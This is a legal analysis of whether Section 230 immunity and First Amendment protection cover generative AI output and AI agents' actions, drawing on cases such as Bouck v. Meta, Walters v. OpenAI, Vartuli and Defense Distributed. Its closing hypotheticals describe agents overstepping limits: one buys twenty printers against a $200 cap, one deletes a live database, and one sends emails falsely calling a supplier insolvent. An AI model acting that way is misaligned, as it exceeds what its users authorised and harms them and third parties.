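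The same court had decided *Forrest v. Meta* a few months earlier. Scammers had impersonated Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, in Facebook ads for sham cryptocurrency investments. Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising software helped determine how the finished ads looked. The judge found a factual dispute about Meta's role and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

*Bouck v. Meta* (24 March 2026) concerned AI-written text. The plaintiffs lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. Ads on Facebook and Instagram drew victims into WhatsApp groups, where the fraudsters urged them to buy a Chinese company's shares. In at least 86 variations of the ads, the scammers impersonated Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America.

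The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Chief Judge Richard Seeborg's opinion. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools. One chose an ad's format and layout. Another recombined the images, text and sound an advertiser had uploaded. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter or add images. Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that the fraud came from the scammers alone.

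Seeborg described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool used that line and added new ones, including a promise of steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". If the scammers had used the tool as alleged, Meta had helped create some of the false statements.

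Meta could reply that a phrase such as "our proven system" is not false in itself. It was false here because no such system existed, and only the advertiser knew that. This is a reasonable argument about blame but a weak one about immunity. Immunity under Section 230 depends on whether someone else supplied the statement, not on whether the company knew it was false, and the journalist had not supplied that phrase.

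On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Financial advisers complained that scammers had used their names and faces in ads for another Chinese penny stock. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had targeted and amplified the ads, but not that Meta had helped write them. Seeborg held that targeting and amplifying the ads amounted to helping scammers spread their own content, and that Section 230 barred most of the claims. The rest failed for other reasons.

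He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions about neutral tools. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a website recommended groups and sent notifications to a man who bought drugs through it and died. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a dating app matched an underage boy with men who assaulted him. In both cases, the features worked the same way for lawful and unlawful communication, and the court found the companies immune.

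*Bouck* and *Suddeth* are unusually easy to compare because they involved the same judge, defendant and type of fraud. The outcome under Section 230 depended on whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had composed part of the message. *Forrest* is harder to classify. As Seeborg read it, the judge in that case thought that making an ad more attractive to draw more viewers could be enough to lose immunity. A more attractive ad may well deceive more people, but it is no more false than a plain one, so *Bouck* is the better application of *Roommates.com*.

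Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thought *Bouck* should worry many company boards, because the plaintiffs had overcome the immunity "relatively easily". One reason it was easy is that Section 230 is an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. At an early stage, plaintiffs need only allege facts that leave the defence in doubt. Meta might later have proved that the scammers wrote every false line themselves.

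On 11 June 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many state-law class actions over false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. To get past Section 230, the plaintiffs had said that Meta helped to write the ads. Meta argued that if that was true, they were suing over Meta's own false statements about a stock, and Seeborg agreed. On 17 July, another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits against Meta for the same reason. Goldman recounts these rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* and calls the pattern the "switcheroo", because the argument that defeats immunity then defeats the claim.

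The dismissal left Seeborg's reasoning about Section 230 intact but untested on appeal. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs amended their complaint to drop their claims about the ads, and now say that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. According to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), Meta called that concession "fatal" when it moved to dismiss again, and Seeborg heard argument in early August. The change makes the case less useful for AI companies, because the scammers typed the messages in those chats.

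### Have AI developers claimed immunity for their own models?

In *Bouck*, Meta invoked Section 230 for text that its own AI had allegedly written, and the defence failed at the first stage. But Meta was also hosting ads that other people had bought, whereas a chatbot company has no advertiser to name as the source of the harmful information.

*Artificial Intelligence Update*, an April 2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that many lawsuits over conversational AI did not depend on Section 230. That was true of the two best-known early cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. OpenAI won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, including lack of fault. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who died by suicide after long conversations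 with a chatbot sued the company, whose main early defence was that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

But OpenAI had already raised Section 230 in another case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and advised him on his method. OpenAI filed its answer in a California court on 25 November. Its main factual defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), was that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said Section 230 barred the claims, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (reposted by 1001rss).

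By April 2026, then, at least one AI developer had raised the defence for its own model, but apparently no court had ruled on it for a chatbot. Defendants tend to list every available defence in an answer, since they may lose any they leave out. This one is in tension with the 2023 Senate testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for such tools. The order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine with other suits in February but did not address immunity. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve cases, so a ruling in the group could affect many families.

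Another test may come from the suit against OpenAI by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack. Her lawyers expected OpenAI to invoke Section 230 and argued against it in the complaint, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). OpenAI moved to dismiss, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi's reply addressed a free speech defence, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. It is unclear whether OpenAI also relied on Section 230.

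It is also unclear whether xAI has relied on Section 230 in the suits over Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In January 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the altered images publicly. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, a South Carolina woman who posted a photo of herself fully clothed and the next day found a version that showed her in a revealing bikini. Another plaintiff counted at least six altered images of herself within two days and reported them to X, according to KQED.

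Under *Roommates.com*, xAI would have a weak claim to immunity for making those images. The woman supplied a harmless photo, another user supplied a request, and Grok produced the picture that did the damage. Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass When It Comes to Deepfake Abuse* reports that Senator Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, does not believe it protects the company. The law professor Ari Waldman is a little more cautious, saying in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that immunity "does not automatically apply".

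X can still claim immunity for what its users make and post themselves. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses a case in which a user's post and Grok's reply appear on the same page. A user posts a fake war video, and other users ask Grok whether it is real. The video is the user's information, but if Grok wrongly confirms it, the confirmation is a new statement.

### Whose information is a model's output?

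Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, makes one of the fuller arguments that immunity applies, in an article summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*. He notes that courts have tended to resolve doubtful cases in favour of immunity, and concludes that the statute's wording protects AI companies because their output stems from what users put in. But he calls this result overbroad and harmful, and would protect only companies that take steps to prevent harm.

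The general argument for immunity is that the user supplies the prompt, other people supplied the training data, and the model only transforms what it receives.

If a user types a false statement and asks a chatbot to repeat it word for word, the user has supplied the information, and the company is in much the same position as the owner of a message board. Most prompts leave more to the model. For example, the lawsuit that the journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize did not mention Walters, and the journalist had not accused him of anything. Even when the user is a content provider, the company can be one too, because the statute includes anyone responsible for the information "in part".

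AI companies train their models largely on text that other people wrote. Veronica Arias, another scholar in the Regulatory Review's survey, argues that because all the content comes from third parties, the company cannot be considered the speaker. She would have policymakers, rather than courts, decide how the law should apply.

Training a model on other people's writing does not by itself make its output their information, since human writers also learn their words and most of their facts from other people. Under the statute, immunity depends on who created or developed the particular information that did the harm, and a model can state a falsehood that appears nowhere in its training data. It is also unclear whether the writers of the training data "provided" anything to the AI company in the legal sense. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a website editor was immune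 for publishing someone's email only if he could reasonably have thought that the sender meant it for publication online. Most writers of training data did publish online, but they did not send their work to an AI company to be published in its answers.

The claim to immunity is stronger when a model copies someone else's text. If a chatbot or an agent quotes a false sentence from a web page and attributes it correctly, the page's author supplied the falsehood. Goldman reads *Bouck* as leaving this argument open. He suggests that Section 230 might cover output that reproduces the user's text or indexed material verbatim, but not anything new the model creates.

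People disagree most over whether generating text is just a way of processing other people's material. Chris Cox, the other co-author of Section 230, thinks it is not. In a 2023 interview quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, he said that Section 230 protects a company only if it did not contribute to creating the content, so the law "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates something illegal. Cox's view does not bind courts, but it matches the law's wording. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reached a similar conclusion that year in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, though he worried about how the resulting liability would affect the industry.

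In a 2023 Techdirt article, Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, which she thought resembled older tools that drew on online material to answer users' queries. She has since changed her position, telling Reason that chatbots do more than "remix" third-party content. In her view, they express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators of the output.

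Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, put the conclusion differently. He told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. That wording is a little off, since Section 230 exists to protect publishers, and OpenAI's difficulty is that it also helps create what it publishes.

Cox and Miers are right about most generated text, but *Marshall's Locksmith* shows that transforming someone else's information does not always forfeit immunity. If a model accurately shortens a libellous article, the libel comes from the article. The summary is like the map pins in *Marshall's Locksmith*, even though the software chose every word. If the model adds an accusation or drops a crucial qualification, the case resembles *Henderson*, and the company has probably contributed to the harm.

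Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who represent businesses, defend immunity for generative tools by arguing that such a tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful, so it is as neutral as the targeting software in *Suddeth*. But courts ask whether a tool is neutral to determine whether the company contributed to the illegality of someone else's content. When the tool itself writes the unlawful part, which a printing press never does, the company has contributed.

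Baran and colleagues make a better point in criticizing Seeborg for suggesting that Meta could be the creator of the ads, when it would have been enough to say that Meta had contributed to them. A company that assists a fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, while some laws hold the maker of a false ad liable without proof of knowledge. The distinction matters a good deal for liability but not for immunity, because a company that is responsible only "in part" also loses protection.

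A more radical argument treats the chatbot itself as the other information content provider, so that the company is hosting the chatbot's speech as it might host a user's. The statute makes this difficult, because only a "person or entity" can be a content provider, and software is not obviously either. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, pointed out in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that granting immunity would cut off the victim's recourse "against anyone", because nobody can collect damages from a chatbot. When Section 230 protects a message board, the victim can at least try to sue the person who wrote the post.

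Some output has mixed authorship. In *Generative AI Is Doomed*, Goldman suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Miers thinks generative AI will eventually need its own form of immunity, and finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user has deliberately got around reasonable safeguards. Her concern is fair, but the current statute does not provide for it. A user who spends an hour tricking a model into writing a libel has helped to create it, but the company may still be responsible in part. The user's trickery would then matter mainly to whether the company had been careless and whether it had caused the harm.

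## When code counts as speech and when as function

An AI agent's tool calls, form entries and database queries are all text, so a company whose agent has done harm can argue that the lawsuit is really about words.

That claim could support two defences. Under Section 230, the company would argue that the text is information and that the plaintiff is suing the company as the publisher of that information. Under the First Amendment, it would argue that the text is speech, which the government may not abridge. The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court that orders someone to pay damages is using the government's power. It can protect a company's own words, which Section 230 never does, but it allows liability for fraud and for many libels.

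Courts have argued since the 1990s over when computer code counts as speech. Most separate what code communicates to a reader from what it makes a machine do, and call code "functional" when only its effect on the machine matters. They also distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if a court must weigh a restriction on it against freedom of speech, and protects the activity if the restriction fails.

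### Code that programmers read

Writing for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reread the three best-known early decisions on code and found them more complicated than "code is speech", the phrase lawyers often use to sum up the early cases.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. Source code is the form of a program that people can read, and a computer can run it only after other software has translated it into object code. A Ninth Circuit majority held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and to review one another's work. The majority took no position on object code, and the dissenting judge called source code "a building tool". The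 court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never did.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another professor challenged the same rules. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The code's function mattered only at the next stage, when the trial court had to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction survives if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens little more speech than necessary.

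The government won under that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and federal copyright law forbids trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment covered the program, because programmers could learn from it even in object code. The court still upheld the law because the law applied to the program only for its ability to make a computer decrypt a disc.

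The Second Circuit also sorted code by its audience. Code that one programmer writes for another can be speech. Code that communicates with an ordinary user may be speech, depending on whether it conveys anything to the user's mind. A command to a computer is never speech. The court added that a program does not become speech just because a person must take some momentary action to run it.

An agent's tool call normally passes from one program to another without anyone reading it, so it is not speech under *Corley*. If the agent first asks the user to approve a purchase, the on-screen description may well be speech, but the user's click would not make the order itself speech.

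### Trading signals that customers had to obey

The rule in *Corley* about commands to computers comes from a case decided a year earlier, which is the closest precedent for AI agents. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, Judge Sack (2000) considered Recurrence, a system sold by Vartuli's company, AVCO, for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency later at a price fixed now. The first two versions were books and the next three were software. Customers connected the software to a live feed of market prices, and it signalled when to buy and sell and where to take profits.

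AVCO advertised that the system had turned a $10,000 account into $544,704. The advertisements did not disclose that this figure came from a simulation. Customers who traded on the system's signals lost substantial sums, and AVCO took in more than $4 million from sales.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that regulates this market, sued for fraud and for failing to register as a trading adviser. The fraud claims raised few constitutional problems, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The registration claim was harder because courts rarely let a government require people to register before they speak, so the result depended on whether Recurrence was speech.

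Sack decided that question by looking at how AVCO had sold the product. AVCO promised in its advertisements that there was nothing to interpret, told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", and warned in one advertisement that a customer needed a "lack of ego". In Sack's words, the customer was to be "an automaton". The signals were words, but they were meant to cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". He considered the usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the pursuit of truth, personal autonomy and the exposure of official abuses, and found that none applied.

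Sack then compared Recurrence to an imaginary version that placed the trades itself. He thought it irrelevant that the real product used words to trigger trades and a person to place them, while the imaginary one would use programming commands and semiconductors.

That comparison matters for agents. Sack had to explain why a person who obeys a screen is like a wire, but he evidently thought it obvious that a signal that triggers a trade directly is not speech. An agent that sends an order to a broker's computer is the case he only imagined, and it is easier to classify as function than the one he decided.

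The ruling has limits. Sack accepted that some customers had probably used Recurrence for information, and that for them its output may have been protected speech. He also warned that instructions are common, as when doctors advise patients or officers command soldiers, and that courts should examine each kind carefully. The trial court had barred AVCO from acting as an unregistered adviser in any form, which could have stopped it from publishing even academic commentary on the markets. Sack's court told the trial judge to confine that order to automatic trading systems. Only two of the three judges joined this part of the opinion, because the third thought it unnecessary to discuss the Constitution.

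In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a year before *Vartuli*, publishers who sold trading advice in books, newsletters, websites, manuals and software defeated the same registration rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. According to FindLaw, the judge found that the agency was regulating speech, not trading. The two decisions are compatible if the publishers' customers read general advice and decided for themselves, which AVCO told its customers not to do.

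Together they suggest that one agent can both speak and act in a single task. An agent that compares three printers and recommends one is giving advice, which the user can reject. The order it then sends to the shop is a trigger. A provider might try to avoid *Vartuli* by writing in its terms that everything the agent produces is only information for the user to check. That could help with the recommendation but not with the order, which takes effect before the user has anything to check.

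### Gun files and the purpose of code

*Defense Distributed* is the latest appeals court ruling on when code counts as speech. The company in the case distributes files for 3D-printing guns that have no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun. The company argued that all computer code is protected speech.

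Krause held on 12 February 2026 that the First Amendment can cover code, but that anyone invoking it must show that their particular use of code expresses or communicates ideas. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to musical scores because code can make things happen by itself and a score cannot. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it.

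Under her test, a court considers:

- the technical form of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files contained or did, and it had turned down a chance to add those facts. So the court did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

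Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not give manufacturers absolute protection from tort liability when defective code makes their products cause damage. That remark was not necessary to the decision, but it describes the likely claims against agent providers more closely than anything in the encryption cases does.

She also compared code to aeronautical charts. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit had treated a book about mushrooms as pure thought and expression but likened a chart to a compass. Krause quoted the law professor Robert Post, who wrote that charts invite their audience "to assume a position of dependence and to rely on them". AVCO had asked its customers for the same dependence, and people who delegate a task to an agent accept much of it too.

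Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code. That may be true of source code that a developer publishes for others to study, but most items on Krause's list count against protecting a command that one machine sends to another.

The Supreme Court may still review the decision. Defense Distributed (2026) asks in its petition whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and says that the Third Circuit has created a conflict with other appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). A win for the company might do little for agent providers, because its petition asks about code that communicates.

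Scholars had described this approach well before Krause adopted it. In *Machine Speech* (2013), Tim Wu argued that courts already follow an unstated rule about functionality. They tend to deny coverage when a company merely carries or handles information, or when the act of communicating itself performs a task. Wu contrasts speech products, such as newspapers and video games, with communication tools, which do something for the user. Under that distinction, a tool call is among the clearest examples of function.

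In *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* (2000), Post argues that code deserves coverage when people publish it as part of a public exchange of ideas, but not when they run it to encrypt their messages. This explains why identical code can be speech in one social setting and not in another, which Wu's contrast between products and tools does not explain. For example, an agent's commands are not speech when the agent sends them to a bank, but they are when a researcher prints them in an article about the agent's mistakes.

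### Feeds that follow the user's habits

An agent provider might reply that its software's choices express the company's own judgment. The best support for this is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that a platform that removes and ranks posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to run on its opinion page. The Court left open whether this holds for feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, concurring, doubted that every decision a company leaves to AI still reflects a human judgment.

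That open question is now being litigated over California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. The law bars companies from showing children feeds that select posts based on their past activity, unless a parent consents or the company does not know that the user is a child. NetChoice, a trade association, was the first to challenge it. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected NetChoice's arguments against the feed rules. He placed feeds on a spectrum from those that convey a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them, and wrote that a court has to know how each one works.

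Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. In its complaint, Meta (2025) said it makes "expressive choices" about which posts to display and in what order. All three companies said their feeds convey roughly the same message, that the user will find this content interesting.

Judge Davila (2026), who is also the judge in the casino-app litigation, was unpersuaded in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He found on 5 August that the companies had left predictive models to determine what is interesting, and that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" was not an expressive judgment. In his view, the feed is "merely a mirror" of what users already seem to like. He cited a brief in which EPIC and 18 scholars accepted that removing hate speech is expressive but denied that maximising the time people spend on a site is.

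Later that month Davila refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). Mackey's *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026) presents the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument that the law also violates teenagers' right to receive recommended posts.

The word "mirror" understates how much a system selects when it picks a few posts from millions to keep someone watching. But Davila's underlying point, that giving people what they seem to want is not the same as telling them something, applies even more clearly to an agent. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Denver and the agent books it, the provider has expressed no view about flights. Refusals are different because a provider that trains its agent never to buy weapons is applying its own standards,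 as the platforms in *Moody* did when they removed posts. The provider could claim that the refusal is expressive, which would help if a customer sued over a purchase the agent declined to make, but not if the suit concerned a harmful purchase it did make.

### Text that a chatbot generates

*Moody* concerned posts that people had written. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over a boy's suicide, a court had to consider text that a model had generated. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the developers compared their chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment covers. Judge Anne Conway replied on 21 May 2025 that listing similar media was not enough. The developers had to show in what way the chatbot's output was like them, and had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.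 (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind a chatbot.)

Conway, ruling on a motion to dismiss, said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. Courthouse News reported her order as a finding that the models are not speech, which goes further than she did. According to the Free Speech Center, she also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's "speech".

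The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the free speech group FIRE called her approach too narrow and said she had misapplied Barrett's concurrence. The think tank AEI published a similar criticism and warned that her reasoning would deter companies from developing AI. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

Scholars are divided in the same way. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the model has no rights, its developer does not choose the specific message and often could not have predicted it, and the user is usually asking for text rather than expressing it. Salib worries mainly that strict constitutional review would block laws against dangerous output, and he wants courts to apply a more lenient test.

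Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They agree that the model has no rights of its own but argue that its developers may, and they put more weight on the rights of users. Users have a right to read what a chatbot writes and to use it to compose their own speech. A state that banned chatbots from criticising the governor would violate those rights even if the developer had no view about the governor.

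That example seems to me decisive against treating all AI output as unprotected, but it applies to little of what agents do. The argument depends on someone reading the text or using it to say something, and nobody does either with a command that moves money between accounts. Scholars who disagree about chatbots could therefore agree about most tool calls.

### Whether a company can keep both defences

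These cases seem to leave an agent provider with an awkward choice. If it calls its agent's act functional, it gives up a First Amendment defense and makes it harder to claim that the plaintiff is suing it as a publisher. If it calls the act its own expression, it may keep the First Amendment defense but loses Section 230 protection by admitting that it is a source of the information. Crowell & Moring describes this kind of trade-off for recommendation algorithms, and the Third Circuit relied on similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*.

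Tran (2026) argues in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that AI companies could lose both defences at once. If a court held that AI output is not speech, Section 230 immunity would have no basis either. She thinks this risk explains why OpenAI defended *Walters* on ordinary defamation grounds. But OpenAI had already invoked Section 230 in the Raine case when she wrote, so the risk evidently did not deter it for long.

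Tran's legal point is also too broad. Section 230 concerns "information", which doesn't have to express anything. Davila's 2022 ruling in the casino-app cases barred claims over hosting and promoting the apps, even though apps perform functions. So a site could be immune from a claim that it should have removed a customer's program, whether or not the program is speech.

Courts decide different questions under the two laws. For the First Amendment, they ask whether an activity expresses something. For Section 230, they ask who supplied the information and whether the claim treats the company as its publisher. Every combination of results is possible:

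| What the company does | First Amendment | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which readers' letters to print online | Covers the choice | Usually protects the company, though *Anderson* points the other way |
| Publishes an article by its own staff | Covers the article | Gives no protection |
| Hosts a customer's purely functional program | Does not cover the program | May bar a claim that the company should have removed it |
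| Runs software that composes and sends a damaging command | Probably does not cover the command | Probably gives no protection |

The choice is therefore not strict for a company that selects other people's words. In its complaint against California, Meta can claim the selection as its own and describe the posts as "user-generated" without contradicting itself. The Fourth Circuit reasoned in much the same way in *M.P. v. Meta*.

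Crowell & Moring draws a more hopeful lesson for platforms from Davila's order, which did not discuss Section 230. The firm reasons that if a feed only mirrors users, it should qualify for immunity. That does not quite follow, because a feed can fail to be the company's expression without being anyone else's information, and a claim about its design may not concern publishing at all. The firm itself cites a New Mexico court that, the day after Davila ruled, denied Section 230 protection to Meta's algorithms and design features. Platforms could therefore lose both the speech defence and Section 230 immunity for similar features, and the firm warns that the same may happen with generative AI.

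Most harmful acts by agents are like the damaging command in the table. Neither defence is likely to work for them, so the provider faces no dilemma. Even if the user had dictated the exact command, a plaintiff could usually sue over what it did to a machine without treating the provider as a publisher.

The distinction between speech and function matters in practice for messages, because a single tool call can contain both. A command to send an email includes an instruction to the mail server and a body that a person will read. If an agent sends 50,000 copies and crashes the recipient's system, the complaint concerns function, whereas a complaint that the body is libelous concerns speech. A provider that responds to the libel complaint by defending the model's wording as the provider's own expression comes close to admitting that it helped create that wording.

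Volokh, Lemley and Henderson offer a partial solution. If protection comes from the user's right to speak, the provider can invoke the First Amendment without claiming the words as its own. Conway allowed something similar for the right to receive speech. This argument is consistent with Section 230 but does not satisfy its requirements. A user may have the right to send a letter that an agent drafted, but a false sentence in it may still have come from the agent's model.

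Federal court procedure also makes the choice easier because defendants may plead inconsistent defences. A provider can argue that the user supplied the words and, if the judge disagrees, that the words are the provider's own protected expression. The provider may lose some credibility by arguing both, but it keeps both defences.

Section 230 and the First Amendment do not give equal protection, though. Section 230 protected AOL despite Zeran's warnings, but the First Amendment would not have protected AOL if it had written the advertisements itself, knowing that they were false.

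## Applying the tests to a purchase, a database deletion and a sent message

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an act by an AI agent. Searches of the web, news and research papers on 6 December 2026 found no ruling on the question and no court filing that raised it, though they can miss lawsuits that nobody has reported. The best-known lawsuit over agents concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose browser lets users send agents to perform tasks on sites such as Amazon. That dispute is about computer crime laws, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

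Lawyers who advise agent developers do not seem to be counting on immunity either. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, warns developers not to assume that building the technology protects them from liability, and it never mentions Section 230. The omission is only weak evidence, since the paper is mainly about how agents gain access to other companies' sites. Any answer for cases A, B and C is therefore a prediction from rulings about other technology, and some of these predictions are much more reliable than others.

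### Case A: twenty printers

If the user sued the agent provider, he would probably allege that it broke a promise to follow his instructions, or that it carelessly built an agent that could spend $4,000 against a $200 limit without asking him. Neither duty is a publisher's duty, because the provider could have met both by enforcing the limit or showing the user the total before paying, without reading or removing anything on the shop's website.

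The user supplied the instruction and the shop supplied the product page, and nothing was wrong with either. The agent's model generated the order, including the number twenty. So even if a court treated sending an order as a kind of publishing, it would find that the harmful part came from the provider's own software.

Section 230 would almost certainly not defeat this claim, because the provider fails the second and third questions independently.

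### Case B: the deleted database

The firm could sue for breach of contract and negligence. Its customers, who have no contract with the agent provider, could sue mainly for negligence. Both would argue that the provider should have kept the agent away from the live database, or made it ask before running a command that could destroy the database. The harmful information is the deletion command, which the model generated.

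The provider's best argument is that the firm and its customers supplied the deleted records, and that *Zeran* lists withdrawing material among a publisher's traditional functions. Courts apply (c)(1) to removals as well as postings. In *Nordheim v. LinkedIn* (2025), included in Goldman's roundup, LinkedIn had suspended a man's account. A federal court ruled that he was trying to hold LinkedIn liable as a publisher, both for leaving up another user's accusations and for keeping him from his own content.

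*Nordheim* would not help a company that both hosts its customer's application and supplies the coding agent, though the company could cite it to argue that it had merely stopped making the customer's information available. LinkedIn was deciding who could publish on its site, while the agent in case B made no decision about what the public should see. A technician who wipes a client's hard drive by mistake breaks the same duty without publishing anything. Subsection (c)(2), on objectionable material, would not help the provider either, because nobody objected to the customer records.

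Section 230 would very probably not bar any of these claims. Under negligence law, though, the customers might struggle to show that the provider owed them any duty.

### Case C: the emails about the supplier

The supplier sues for libel, alleging that the provider had a duty not to spread a false and damaging statement. This is the classic claim against a publisher, so the provider wins on the second question. The harmful information is the statement that the supplier is insolvent, and the result depends on who that statement came from.

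Suppose first that the model made up the supplier's insolvency while drafting a routine message about late deliveries. Nobody else had said that the supplier was insolvent, so there is no other content provider to name. *Bouck* supports the same conclusion, and Graham Ryan, a lawyer whose article The Regulatory Review summarizes, predicts that courts will not extend Section 230 to generative AI that materially contributes to content. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that *Bouck* is not binding and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

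The closest precedent on sent messages is *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, which concerned emails that LinkedIn had sent to its users' contacts. Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the case in November 2014. When people joined, LinkedIn asked for access to their email accounts and then listed their contacts with every box already ticked. In one example it had selected 1,132 people, though the page displayed only the first ten until the user scrolled down. If the user clicked "Add to Network", LinkedIn sent each selected contact an invitation in the user's name. It sent a reminder a week later to anyone who had not joined, and another a week after that.

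Nine users sued, saying that LinkedIn had used their names without their consent to advertise itself. Koh had already held that they consented to the first invitation, so only the reminders were in dispute. LinkedIn argued that the users had supplied the essential content, which it had only republished.

Koh disagreed because a company can help to create a message even when the user is also a source of it, and because these reminders did not repeat the invitation. The invitation read, "I'd like to add you to my professional network", whereas the second reminder contained a notice that the user was waiting and a question about how the recipient would like to respond. She also relied on allegations that LinkedIn had written the text, decided how many reminders to send and when, and given users no way to edit them.

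Goldman usually criticizes rulings against Section 230, but in a comment on *LinkedIn Can't Shake Publicity Rights Claims Based on Reminder Emails*, a post on his blog, he said he could see why Koh ruled as she did. He suspected that LinkedIn had thought of the defence only in desperation.

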